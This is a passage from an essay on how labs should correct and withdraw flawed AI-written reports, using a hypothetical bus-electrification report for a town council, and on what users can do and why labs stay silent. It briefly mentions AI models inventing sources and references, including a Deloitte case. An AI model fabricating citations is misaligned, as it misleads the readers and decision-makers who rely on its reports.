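| One electric bus can't replace one diesel bus | 140 | Withdraw the report | Everyone it can reach |

The dead link is the source for the diesel price of €1.50 a litre. An employee finds the page in a web archive, and it gives the same price. The lab replaces the link, numbers the new file 1.1 and adds a line to the change log. The new file doesn't need a notice at the top, because no reader has to change their mind, and people who see a notice for every dead link may start to ignore them.

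If a web page cited for a price is gone and the archive has no copy, the lab should mark the price as unsupported until someone finds another source. If the page never existed, the model invented the source. The lab should then publish a correction and check the other references, because invented references tend to occur together.

The wrong charging time affects one recommendation, that the town buy ten chargers for its 40 buses. The report assumes that charging a bus takes two hours and that the depot has eight hours each night, so one charger can serve four buses. An engineer points out that these batteries take four hours, so each charger can serve only two buses and the town needs 20 chargers. At €50,000 each, the cost rises from €500,000 to €1 million.

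Five claims are wrong: the charging time, the number of buses per charger, the number of chargers, their cost and the recommendation itself. The lab should correct all five in version 1.2 and put a notice at the top of the earlier versions: "Charging takes four hours, not two. The depot needs 20 chargers, costing €1 million, not ten costing €500,000. The estimate of the town's energy bill has not changed." The lab should also phone the council, because an email might go unread until after the vote.

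Withdrawing the report would deprive the council of 195 unaffected claims a week before it needs them. Changing the numbers without a notice would be worse, because two councillors could come to the vote with different cost figures and not know why.

The false assumption is that one electric bus can replace one diesel bus. Each bus travels 60,000 km a year, or 200 km a day over 300 days. The report lists the electric model's range as 250 km, but in winter the range falls to 150 km, so the bus can't finish the day on one charge. The town would need more buses, or chargers along the routes and a new timetable. Suppose 140 claims depend on the assumption, including the purchase cost, the number of drivers and most of the recommendations.

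Here the lab should withdraw the report. It could rewrite the 140 claims, but it would have to check the new text as it would a new report, and the council shouldn't rely on the recommendations until that check is done. The lab should leave the old version readable under the withdrawal notice and list the 60 claims that don't depend on the assumption, such as the diesel price. If identifying those claims takes several days, it should post the notice first and add the list later.

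The number of affected claims is only a guide to how a lab should respond. If a medical report's only error is a dangerous drug dose, the lab should take the report out of use until it has fixed the dose. In less clear cases, the lab can ask whether someone who followed the report's main conclusions would now make a different decision.

### What users can do

Users can start by saving the file they relied on, with its version number and the date. If the lab later announces that versions 1.0 and 1.1 are wrong, users will know whether they are affected. They should also note which claims they used. A council officer who has written down "20 chargers, claim 59, version 1.2" can check a correction notice in a minute.

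Users should then check the report's status each time they reuse it, and again just before they publish work or make decisions that rely on it. In medicine, many reviews came out after a journal had already retracted a trial they used. For an AI-written report, users should check the lab's own page and change log, because retraction databases are unlikely to include it.

Most users can't verify all 200 claims in a report, but they can verify the ones their decision depends on. Suppose a decision depends on five claims that are each 95% likely to be right. If errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If checking each claim against its source catches nine in ten errors, the chance that no error remains rises to about 98%. At half an hour per claim, checking these five takes two and a half hours, compared with 100 hours for the whole report. The council would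 have learned the real charging time from one call to the manufacturer.

It helps to check a claim against a source that the report didn't use. Opening the cited page can show that the AI system misread it, but not that the page itself is wrong.

A user who learns of an error should tell the lab and anyone they gave the claim to, preferably in the same way they passed it on. For example, if an officer presented the cost of chargers at a meeting, the correction should be on the agenda of the next one. The message should give the old claim, the new one and what changes as a result. If the user asks an AI tool to revise a document after a correction, they should also tell it which conclusions still stand, because models sometimes discard too much.

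### The cost, and the incentive to stay silent

A large lab can afford to handle reported errors. Suppose it publishes 1,000 reports a year with ten errors each, and readers report one in ten of those errors. If each of the 1,000 reported errors takes two hours to confirm and correct, the work takes 2,000 hours a year, or a little more than one full-time employee. Checking mistaken complaints would add to this. Finding and correcting the other 9,000 errors would take far more time, so labs should concentrate on claims that people are using.

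The procedure also depends on people outside the lab who know enough to notice an error. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, describes a worst case in which AI produces so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human experts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He thinks this is unlikely. But even a smaller loss of expertise would leave more errors unreported. This gives labs a practical reason to fund the work that AGMAI asked them to support.

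Incentives are a harder problem than cost. A lab loses nothing when an error goes unnoticed, but correcting one takes work and may bring bad publicity. The Leiden Declaration warns that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and a company that advertises its model with a new result has a reason not to disclose a gap in the proof. A lab with an open error page may also look less reliable than a competitor that publishes no corrections, even if the lab's reports are better.

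Admitting an error may do less damage than labs fear. In 2013, Susan Feng Lu and three colleagues compared the earlier papers of authors who had a paper retracted with similar papers by other people. Citations of the authors' earlier work fell by an average of 6.9% a year after the retraction, but there was no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves. Authors who report their own errors may have been more trusted to begin with, and a company's customers may react differently from scientists. Still, the result suggests that readers take into account whether people admitted a mistake themselves.

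Labs can publish how long they take to answer a reported error and how many errors their own staff found first. Both are fairer measures of how a lab handles errors than the total number of corrections, which rises when a lab looks harder. Labs could also pay people who report confirmed errors, with more for errors that change a conclusion. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long paid $2.56 to the first person to report each error in his books, and software companies pay much larger sums for reports of security flaws.

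Customers can also use a contract to require corrections. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee only after an outsider had exposed the invented references. A government could hold back part of the fee for a year and release it if the supplier corrects every confirmed error within a week. The supplier would then lose that money if it ignored an error, but not if it admitted the error and corrected it in time.
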